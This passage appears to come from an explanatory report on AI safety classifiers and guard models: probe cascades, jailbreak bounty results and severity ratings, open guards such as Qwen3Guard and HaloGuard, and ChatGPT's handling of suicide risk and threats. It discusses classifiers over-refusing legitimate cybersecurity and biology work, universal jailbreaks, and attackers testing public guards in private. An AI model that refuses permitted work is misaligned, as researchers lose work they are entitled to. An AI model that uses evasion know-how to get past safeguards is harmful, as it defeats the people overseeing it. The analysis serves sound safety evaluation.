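The probe and the text classifiers tended to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared how they ranked the red-team exchanges and found that the probe agreed less with a text classifier than two text classifiers agreed with each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and the compute-intensive classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of two text classifiers.

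A plausible explanation is that the probe and the text classifier use different evidence. A text classifier has to infer the meaning of a disguised request from its wording. The protected model must also interpret the request to give a useful answer, so its activations may reveal the meaning even when the wording doesn't. But a probe only adds up weighted activations, and a text classifier may recognise more complicated patterns.

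The benefit of a second check depends on how often it catches what the first one missed:

share missed by both = share the probe misses × share of those that the classifier also misses

Suppose the probe and the classifier each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the classifier misses half of the attacks that get past the probe, 5% get past both. If they always fail on the same attacks, 10% get past both, and the classifier adds no protection.

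In a cascade, the more compute-intensive check runs only on what the lighter check flags. It can remove false alarms, but it can't catch attacks the lighter check missed, even if the two checks tend to make different errors.

The 2026 system reduces this problem by escalating readily. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier, and the system ends up refusing only about one in 110 of those conversations. It makes the decision from a combined score:

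final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives an escalated conversation a score of −1 and the classifier gives it +4, the final score is 1.25. With a hypothetical threshold of 0, the system would block the conversation even though the probe alone would not.

Their errors are still unlikely to be fully independent. The probe learned from another text classifier's labels, and all of them were trained on examples based on the same kind of constitution, so they may share its gaps. The researchers also measured agreement on past attacks, but a determined attacker could look for a new one that gets past both checks.

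### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic ran the finished system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month with blocking turned off, and red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours attacking it. The table compares it with the three earlier designs and shows compute relative to the design with separate input and output classifiers.

| System | Compute | Refusals | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | 95% range |
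|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011–0.0320 |
| Two text classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 |

The last column is a separate calculation from Cunningham and colleagues' counts, not a result they reported. It uses a Poisson model, which treats discoveries as random events that occur at a steady average rate. Cunningham and colleagues describe the newest system as the most robust of the four.

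One discovery in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the oldest design's rate of 0.0187. If the newest system were no safer than the oldest, we would expect 3.7 discoveries in that many queries, but would still have about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The newest system may well be safer, but a single discovery is too little evidence to establish that.

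The evidence is better for judging requests and responses together, as all three newer designs do. These designs had a combined eight discoveries in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If the true rates were equal, a result at least this favourable to the newer designs would occur between 4% and 5% of the time.

Even these figures understate the uncertainty, because one person may send thousands of queries while developing the same idea. Anthropic also changed the rules between rounds. For the two staged systems, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions and raised the top reward to $35,000. It paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting them.

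A bounty programme can also miss what more skilled attackers would find. No attack from the programme got the system with two text classifiers to answer all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and considerable effort. They report none for the newest system, though they don't say whether the same experts tested it.

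The new system's refusal rate is 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for a later version of the older design that Cunningham and colleagues also built. They compare the new system with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, which makes the fall look larger. The two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the newest one.

The reduction in compute is much clearer. If the separate classifiers add roughly the 23.7% to inference compute measured in 2025, the newest system would add less than 1%.

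Later outside tests of leading models have had mixed results. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that a search using publicly known techniques found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. However, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that researchers have found one for Sol.

### OpenAI's two-tier biology monitor

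In July 2025, OpenAI described a different cascade for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use tools. A fast classifier checks only whether text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model decides whether it gives direct help with weapons, practical help with risky dual-use work, or only general scientific information. The cascade checks the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answer.

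A topic classifier has a simpler task because it doesn't have to distinguish a dangerous question from a student's. But it sends both to the slower model, whereas Anthropic's probe is meant to escalate only conversations that look harmful.

In OpenAI's tests, the topic classifier had a recall of 96.0% for biology-related content. The reasoning model had a recall of 83.8% for dangerous content on a deliberately difficult set, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. If both rates applied to the same attacks and the errors were independent, the monitor would catch about 80% of them (0.960 × 0.838). Recall should be higher on more typical dangerous requests.

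The model's own safety training provides another layer. On difficult prompts from biologists, the model gave safe answers 87.9% of the time without the monitor. If the monitor caught 80% of the other 12.1%, unsafe answers would reach the user on about 2.4% of the prompts. The true figure is probably higher, because a prompt that gets past the model's training may also be harder for the monitor to recognise.

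The UK government's AI Security Institute tested early versions over four rounds and found seven universal attacks, all of which OpenAI patched. The institute had more information than an ordinary attacker would, including the monitor's written reasoning. The nonprofit FAR.AI found only partial bypasses, but warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure.

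### Classifiers in 2026 models and their cost to researchers

By 2026, both companies used classifiers for cybersecurity as well as biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" cyber capability, the second-highest level in its risk framework. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes added classifiers that read the activations of the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, and can interrupt an unsafe answer. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, the system pauses the answer while another check determines whether to block it.

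OpenAI relies heavily on these filters. When it switched off the biology filters for outside testers, they found Sol highly capable on all their biology benchmarks, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing a working attack on a software flaw. Low-risk dual uses include scanning public systems, and benign uses include debugging and installing security patches. The classifiers also block a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones, because Anthropic sets the threshold low to avoid missing dangerous requests. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and it is larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

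This policy is hardest on people with legitimate reasons to ask. Penetration testers break into a client's systems with permission so that the client can fix the flaws. Their ordinary work is on Anthropic's high-risk list, and the company expects to keep blocking it until it can better identify trustworthy users. Biologists have similar problems. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent reported 25 cases in which it seemed too cautious in safe conversations about biology.

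An average refusal rate can hide how much refusals affect a small group. Suppose a system refuses 0.05% of all requests, biology research makes up 0.5% of requests, and all the refused requests are for biology research. The system would then refuse one in ten of the researchers' requests and none of anyone else's.

Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, so OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex easily retry a prompt on a less capable model. A weaker model should give an attacker less help and will be good enough for many routine questions, but it is less useful to a researcher who chose Sol because the work was difficult.

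Vetting users is a more direct solution. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it was building a programme to give approved biologists detailed answers to dual-use questions while still blocking help with weapons. This would spare them many false alarms, but safety would depend partly on the vetting and on how well approved organisations protect their accounts.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

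Developers also need to decide how urgently to respond when somebody gets past their classifiers. According to AI Frontiers, the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged cyber jailbreak that worked only on a narrow range of tasks. There was no agreed way to describe how serious such a jailbreak was.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released a draft framework for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains:

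| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools and models | Similar abilities to a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to guide the model | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up |

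The first two rows measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The framework adds the scores to produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits the effect of the other scores, so a jailbreak that adds no capability can't get a high rating just because it is easy to use.

The framework measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. A similar draft that Anthropic published in July 2026 illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

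This helps developers concentrate on jailbreaks that give attackers something new, but it also means that a rating can fall without anyone fixing the problem. If another company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of a well-protected model can get a lower rating because attackers can find similar help elsewhere, even though the jailbreak is no less harmful. The Forum says that a score of zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless.

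Ratings can also rise suddenly. A jailbreak that took months of expert work might score 0 for ease of discovery, then 3 as soon as someone publishes it. A developer who postpones a repair because of a low likelihood score is therefore relying on the method staying secret.

The draft doesn't cover the chemical and biological jailbreaks that Constitutional Classifiers were built to stop. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

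## Open guard models from Llama Guard to HaloGuard

Anthropic has not released its Constitutional Classifiers, so developers who build on other companies' models need a different safeguard. Many use an open-weight guard model, which anyone can download, run and modify.

### How a guard model labels a conversation

A guard model usually receives a list of harm categories, the conversation to check and instructions for how to answer. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's email account, and the chatbot explains how. Before showing the response, the application sends the exchange to Qwen3Guard, a guard from Alibaba's Qwen Team. The guard should label the response unsafe, categorise it as "non-violent illegal acts" and indicate that the chatbot did not refuse. The application then uses these labels to block the response.

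A guard generates its label by assigning a probability to each option, as any language model does when it generates a word. The application can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score and set its own threshold for blocking. If the score is 0.6, a tutoring service for children might block the response while a tool for crime writers lets it through.

Meta introduced this design in 2023 with Llama Guard, a language model trained to sort requests and responses by a list of risks. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a newer guard, earlier open guards used roughly 9 to 14 risk categories.

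A developer who downloads a guard also adopts its makers' definition of harm. Qwen3Guard's nine categories include "politically sensitive topics", which covers deliberately spreading false information about governments, historical events or public figures. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen Team tested guards on its own collection of Chinese political prompts. Its largest guard scored 88.6, while seven guards from other developers scored between 5.7 and 48.3. Poor Chinese doesn't fully explain the low scores, because one of the seven, WildGuard, scored 82.0 on a Chinese translation of a general safety test but only 17.8 on the political one. Its makers probably used a different list of harms.

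These are also F1 scores, but they combine precision and recall instead of safety and over-refusal. For example, if a guard catches 90% of harmful prompts (recall) and 60% of its flags are correct (precision), its F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.72, usually written as 72.

### Qwen3Guard's label for borderline content

The Qwen Team trained its guard on more than 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people and others generated by language models. The team paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard wouldn't treat the word "make" as a warning sign. Models with safety training rarely write harmful responses, so the team used base models to produce them.

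Qwen3Guard can label content "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe. The team split its data in half and used one half to train two models, the first with extra safe examples and the second with extra unsafe ones. Both models then labelled the other half, and the team marked examples as controversial where the models disagreed. The label therefore identifies cases where the verdict depends on the mix of training examples, which people might not find controversial.

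A developer can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The better choice depends heavily on the test, as these F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter guard show:

| Test of English prompts | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |

The Aegis labellers defined harm more strictly than the labellers of the other two tests. The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 over seven tests, using the better mode's score on each. Either mode alone averages about 86. That lower figure is a better guide to performance in use, because a developer can't switch modes to suit each prompt.

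The team also made a streaming version, which scored about two points lower on average than the original. For about 86% of the 813 harmful or controversial responses in a separate test, its first flag fell in the sentence where human annotators thought the problem began.

### Giving the guard a policy to read

Developers who change the policy behind a conventional classifier have to collect new examples and retrain the classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, instead takes the developer's policy as input along with the content. It reasons about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests that a gaming forum could use the model to find posts about cheating, or a review site could use it to find fake reviews.

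OpenAI trained an internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements about policies. Safety Reasoner lets OpenAI launch a product with a strict policy and relax the policy later without retraining the classifier. Its reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing in some recent launches. To reduce this, OpenAI uses it as the second stage of cascades like the biology monitor described earlier.

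In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger of the two public models got 46.3% of cases right on an internal test, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 Thinking and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. These figures look low partly because each case involved several policies and counted as correct only if the model got every one right. If errors were independent, a model would need to be right about 85.7% of the time on each of five policies to score 46.3% (0.857⁵), or 92.6% of the time on each of ten. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so we can't work out the accuracy on a single policy.

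OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. It also warns that the model's reasoning may contain invented content that doesn't match the policy. A developer can read the reasoning to find out why the model flagged a post, but shouldn't assume that it describes the policy correctly.

### When a guard judges the request and ignores the response

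HaloGuard, from the US company Astroware AI, applies Anthropic's constitution-based training to open guards, using 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. HaloGuard 1.0, released in July 2026, checks only requests. For every harmful subcategory, its makers generated harmless requests on the same topic with similar vocabulary, so that the guard would have to learn the difference in intent. On seven public tests, the smaller version averaged an F1 of 90.9, wrongly flagging 4.3% of harmless requests and missing 9.5% of harmful ones.

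HaloGuard 2.0 checks responses as a chatbot writes them. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) report in *HaloGuard 2.0* that their first attempt learned to judge the request instead. Only 2.2% of the 144,721 harmful responses in its training data began with any harmless text. In the rest, every token was labelled "unsafe", including the first. At the first token, a guard has little to go on except the request, so training rewarded it for predicting from the request whether the response would be harmful. It could then keep that prediction for the rest of the response and still be right most of the time.

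Lenin and colleagues tested for this shortcut with 332 matched pairs. Each pair contained two responses to the same request, one that became harmful partway through and one that stayed safe. The guard flagged both responses in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%. It flagged only the harmful one in 13.9% and never flagged only the safe one.

They argue that a guard that read the responses would sometimes get a pair the wrong way round. This is weak evidence, because a guard that read them well wouldn't either. The timing of the flags is more convincing. On the harmful responses, the guard's first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. In a later version, 37.4% of false alarms came within the first three tokens, before the chatbot had written anything of substance.

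To correct this, Lenin and colleagues generated 106,043 more responses. They paired each safe response with a harmful one that answered the same request and had similar length and vocabulary. About half of the harmful responses opened with safe text, such as a caveat or a refusal. The guard could no longer tell the two apart by the request alone, so it had to learn where the harm started.

Two failed attempts show why the pairs had to be written so carefully. In one, the researchers relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding harmful twins. This halved the false positive rate but reduced recall by 17 percentage points, apparently because the guard began to classify whole topics as safe. In the other, different language models wrote the safe and harmful twins. The guard's accuracy on matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on public tests rose by only 0.16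 points, probably because it had learned to recognise each model's writing style.

The researchers trained a copy of the original guard on the new pairs, then averaged its parameters with the original's. On six public tests, average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6 and false alarms fell by 38%. The final guard has 0.8 billion parameters but scored about the same as Qwen3Guard's 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which classify a response only after processing all of it.

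These scores probably overstate how well the guard would do on new data, because the researchers based some of the new training examples on the original guard's mistakes on the same six tests. They excluded copies of the test responses. When they chose the thresholds on half of each test and scored the guard on the other half, the average was still 83.3. But the training examples drew on mistakes from both halves, so this checks only whether the thresholds work on data that wasn't used to choose them.

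It is also unclear how much the released guard still relies on the request, because Lenin and colleagues don't report its score on the matched pairs. In an earlier round, the averaged model had a recall of 47.6% for harm that began partway through a response. The retrained model alone reached 72.6%, but its F1 on the public tests was almost five points lower. A developer who mainly wants to catch harm early might therefore prefer a guard that gives the retrained model more weight in the average.

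### New prompts, other languages and innocent words

Qwen3Guard did much worse on new prompts than on public ones in an outside test. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard classified about 91% of the public prompts correctly but only 34% of the new ones, worse than random guessing. Sampling error on 145 prompts is roughly 8 percentage points either way, too small to explain the drop.

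Another guard, Granite Guardian 3.2, lost only 6.3 points on the new prompts, which suggests that Qwen3Guard's larger drop was not just due to harder prompts. Qwen3Guard may have adapted too closely to public tests, or its training data may have overlapped with them.

The usual way of testing can hide this problem. Researchers often train a classifier on part of each dataset and test it on the rest, so it can score well by learning each dataset's quirks. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) instead tested a linear probe for malicious prompts on whole datasets kept out of training. On a standard measure of how well it ranked malicious prompts above harmless ones, the probe scored 8.4 percentage points higher under the usual method than on these unfamiliar datasets.

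Performance also varies between languages. Lenin and colleagues trained a multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 and tested it on the same conversations in 17 languages:

| Language | F1 | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.1 | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| Thai | 73.9 | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Hindi | 64.2 | 22.2% | 12.8% |

A Hindi speaker would therefore get less protection and more false alarms than an English speaker having the same conversation. Changing the threshold wouldn't fix both problems.

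The gap can be far wider in guards built mainly for English. In the Qwen Team's tests of toxic prompts, WildGuard's F1 fell from 93.9 in English to 17.3 in Arabic. Qwen3Guard in strict mode scored 92.1 in English and 88.4 in Arabic, and averaged 83.9 across 30 less common languages. The Qwen Team was testing its own model against competitors, but small choices in the set-up can't explain differences this large.

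Loose mode reduced Qwen3Guard's F1 to 74.8 in English and 43.9 in the 30 other languages. The guard seems to label many more harmful prompts "controversial" in those languages, and loose mode lets them through. A developer who chose loose mode after testing only in English could lose much of the protection in other languages without noticing. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but 13 languages make up about 94% of its training data.

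A single score for a language can also hide differences between its dialects. *SalamahBench* (2026), which measures the safety of Arabic language models by dialect, uses Qwen3Guard to label text. If the guard is less accurate in one dialect than another, its mistakes could make models appear safer or less safe in that dialect than they are.

Guards can also flag harmless text because it contains alarming words. Lenin and colleagues describe false alarms about "coke" the drink, "shoot" in photography and "kill the lights". They included innocent uses of such words in their new training examples. On a test consisting mostly of safe responses to alarming-sounding questions, the false positive rate fell from 14.1% to 5.4%.

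### Why safety scores depend on the tool

Developers often use a guard to measure how safe another model is, and the result can depend heavily on which guard they choose. The 790 WildChat prompts that Mu and colleagues used to test rule-based rewards are a good example. The table shows the share of answers that each of their three tools rated unsafe:

| Model's training | OpenAI's rule-based grader | OpenAI's moderation model | Llama Guard 2 |
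|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 30.66% | 26.30% | 14.33% |
| Rule-based rewards | 3.97% | 4.10% | 4.81% |
| Human safety data | 0.18% | 1.01% | 1.24% |

The three tools rated 69.34%, 73.70% and 85.67% of the helpful-only model's answers as safe. The model and the prompts were the same, but one tool found more than twice as many unsafe answers as another.

Llama Guard 2 flagged the fewest answers from the helpful-only model but the most from the other two. If it differed from the other tools only in having a higher threshold, it would have flagged the fewest every time. The tools must therefore differ in which answers they classify as harmful, so a lower threshold would not make them agree.

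The tool used to grade answers also affects how much safety training seems to help. Rule-based rewards removed 87% of the unsafe answers according to OpenAI's grader, but 66% according to Llama Guard 2. All three tools ranked the models in the same order, so we can be more confident about which model was safest than about how much safer it was.

The three tools gave similar scores to the models with safety training, but such tools don't always agree. In one experiment, the Qwen Team used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as a reward to train a small chat model. When safety was the only goal, the model's refusal rate on a mostly harmful set of prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The team then rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, and the rate fell to 5.3%. WildGuard rated 98.1% of the final model's answers safe, while a general-purpose Qwen model rated only 86.5% safe and so counted about seven times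 as many unsafe answers.

Some disagreements between guard models come from their policies. HaloGuard's evaluation leaves out a common test of toxic language because its constitution doesn't treat an insult or a slur in a response as harmful unless the response also helps someone do harm. Qwen3Guard's policy lists hate speech and offensive language as unsafe. HaloGuard could therefore rate a rude answer safe and Qwen3Guard rate it unsafe, even if both applied their policies perfectly.

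Test labels can also be wrong. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by one version of their guard and concluded that about two-thirds were real mistakes. They attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to differences in policy, with some errors counted under both. They were judging their own guard by their own constitution, so other reviewers might attribute more of the errors to the guard.

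A claim that a model is "96% safe" therefore means little unless the developer also names the classifier, its policy and its threshold. Developers should compare models using the same classifier, preferably not the one used in training, as the Qwen Team did. Using a second classifier and having people review the answers on which the two disagree would also help show whether a difference between models reflects harm or just the choice of classifier.

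### Anyone running an open model can leave the guard out

A guard protects people only if someone runs it. When a company offers a model through its own website, users can't switch off the company's monitors, but someone who downloads an open-weight model controls everything around it and can leave out the guard. Even with gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI says developers decide "how, if at all," to use the verdicts.

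Publishing a better guard therefore does little to stop someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model in private. Safety training is harder to leave out because it is part of the model, but as described earlier, further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it. If a model could give serious help with a biological weapon, its developer shouldn't treat an optional guard as a reason to release the weights.

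Most developers of public chatbots have good reasons to keep a guard, though. They may want to protect their users, obey the law or avoid embarrassing responses, and the people most likely to misuse their service can't remove the guard. Many of these developers couldn't afford to build one. ROOST, a nonprofit formed by OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox with $27 million, aims to give smaller platforms shared safety tools, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. ROOST helped OpenAI prepare gpt-oss-safeguard and write the *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, which explains how to turn a platform's rules into a policy the model can apply.

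A small guard can run on fairly little computing power. In its developers' tests, HaloGuard 2.0 monitored 64 responses at once on a single high-end graphics processor and took about 24 milliseconds to check the next token of all 64.

Publishing a guard also lets outsiders test it, and one such comparison showed that Qwen3Guard did poorly on new prompts. But attackers can also try prompts on their own copy until one gets through, without a provider seeing the failed attempts. A platform that uses a public guard can make this harder by training it further on the platform's own examples or by adding a second, private check.

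## Detecting distress and threats of violence in ChatGPT

A guard model usually labels one request or response at a time, and developers train it mainly on examples of people asking for something harmful. Someone in a mental health crisis may not be trying to get past a safeguard. The danger can grow over weeks of conversation in which few messages look alarming on their own, and the person at risk is often the user. A company that finds a suicidal teenager or a possible gunman among its users also has to decide whether to tell anyone.

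### What the Raine family alleges

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their son, a 16-year-old in California, had died by suicide that April. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began discussing suicidal thoughts with it. His parents accuse OpenAI of distributing a defective product that gave a minor instructions for suicide, and of failing to warn parents about the danger.

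In their *First Amended Complaint*, the parents allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image in their son's chats for self-harm and other kinds of content. By their count, the system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with scores above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025. The family says OpenAI's systems still never stopped a conversation.

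If these figures are right, a badly chosen threshold can't explain the lack of a response. A threshold of 50% would have produced 181 alarms, and one of 90% would still have produced 23. The rising number of flags was also a warning, even for someone who distrusted the individual scores.

The family argues that OpenAI could have stepped in, because ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics. It is less clear what anyone at the company could have seen at the time. The family says that OpenAI's systems tracked the crisis as it happened, but also that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" the warning signs, which suggests that OpenAI could have run such an analysis but not that it did.

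The family also alleges that on the day Raine died, he sent a photograph of his preparations, and OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that outside developers can also use, gave it a self-harm score of 0%. Months of earlier messages made the photograph's meaning plain, but a classifier that scores each image separately can't use those messages.

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that the full chats show that ChatGPT did not cause the death, that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI also blamed "misuse", because its terms forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed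 to act", according to Thubron.

OpenAI's 100 referrals and the family's 377 flags can both be accurate, because a model can recommend a helpline every time without anyone at the company learning about the conversation. The two sides also disagree about context. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

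In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, including the Raines', be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August, another judge approved the team of lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' case, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The coordinated case was therefore still at an early stage, and the Raines' claims remained allegations.

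### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

On the day the Raines sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. Parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline when somebody first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI also said its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a conversation was and let through content they should have blocked.

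OpenAI doesn't explain why the training weakens. One plausible reason is that models tend to make each new piece of text fit what came before, as described in the section on safe-completions. A long, intimate exchange gives the model far more text to stay consistent with than a single question does.

Testing can easily miss failures that occur in longer conversations. The Raine family infers from the GPT-5 system card that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o, the model in the case, with one prompt at a time. GPT-4o scored 100% on those tests for handling requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% on a newer test that used conversations with several turns, according to the *First Amended Complaint*. The newer test may also have used harder requests, so we can't attribute the whole drop to length. But the perfect score was a poor guide to how the model would behave in longer conversations.

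Heavy users would face more risk than light users even if a model's reliability never changed. Raine's family says that he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, about half of which would have been replies from ChatGPT. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a rate invented for illustration, and that failures are independent. A person who receives 325 replies a day would have a 28% chance of at least one harmful reply each day and about a 90% chance over a week. Someone who receives ten replies a day would have a 7% chance over a week.

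Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which the company says apply safety guidelines more consistently. This helps only when the system detects the distress. It works like the cascades described earlier, except that the slower model answers the user instead of checking the faster model's work.

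### Estimating how many users are at risk

OpenAI published its first results in October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. By February 2026, more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week would be having such conversations.

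Such an estimate is sensitive to small errors in detection, because a monitor flags some people who are not at risk and misses some who are:

share flagged = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose the monitor has a recall of 80% and flags 0.15% of users. If its false positive rate is 0.006%, about 0.18% of users are really at risk. If the rate is 0.07%, only about 0.10% are. OpenAI doesn't publish the monitor's recall or false positive rate, and it says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

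Rarity also makes some high accuracy figures almost meaningless. The Raine family cites documentation in which OpenAI claims up to 99.8% accuracy for its self-harm classifier. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If accuracy means the share of messages classified correctly, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate.

OpenAI's October figures on how ChatGPT responds are more informative. It estimated that recent changes had led to a 65% drop in the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm. On a separate set of difficult conversations, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of compliant answers rose from 77% with the previous GPT-5 model to 91% with the new one, so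 the failure rate fell by about 61%, from 23% to 9%.

The model probably improved, since clinicians and the automated test both found fewer bad answers. But in real use, OpenAI can measure only the conversations that it detects. If its systems don't recognise that somebody is in danger, a bad answer to that person won't count as a failure. OpenAI also doesn't give the starting rate, so it is hard to tell from a 65% reduction how many bad answers remain. It reports over 95% reliability in a set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. If it counted each conversation once, up to one in 20 still went wrong.

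Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed between 71% and 77% of the time. Two people choosing at random between "desirable" and "undesirable" would agree half the time, so the clinicians partly share a standard. The 91% in the automated test therefore measures how often the model followed OpenAI's guidelines, guidelines that some clinicians would dispute in particular cases.

### An account that OpenAI closed before a mass shooting

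On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people, including five students, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then shot herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months earlier, after detecting concerning behaviour, but did not notify the police, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

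British Columbia has since sued OpenAI in California. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports the province's allegations that human reviewers advised the company to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and that the company could have prevented the shooting by following their advice. OpenAI discovered that the attacker had opened a second account. Altman apologised for not alerting the authorities when the company banned the first account, and OpenAI committed to reporting credible threats.

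Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the police could have prevented the attack, because that depends on what the attacker wrote and what else the police knew. The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about its policies and the attacker's use of its products. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company handles threats, without mentioning Tumbler Ridge. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag accounts and conversations. Trained reviewers then read the flagged messages and the surrounding conversation, and consider any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case to investigators, who assess the risk in more depth against structured criteria. If the investigators find an "imminent and credible risk"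 of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. When it bans someone, it also tries to close that person's other accounts and prevent new ones.

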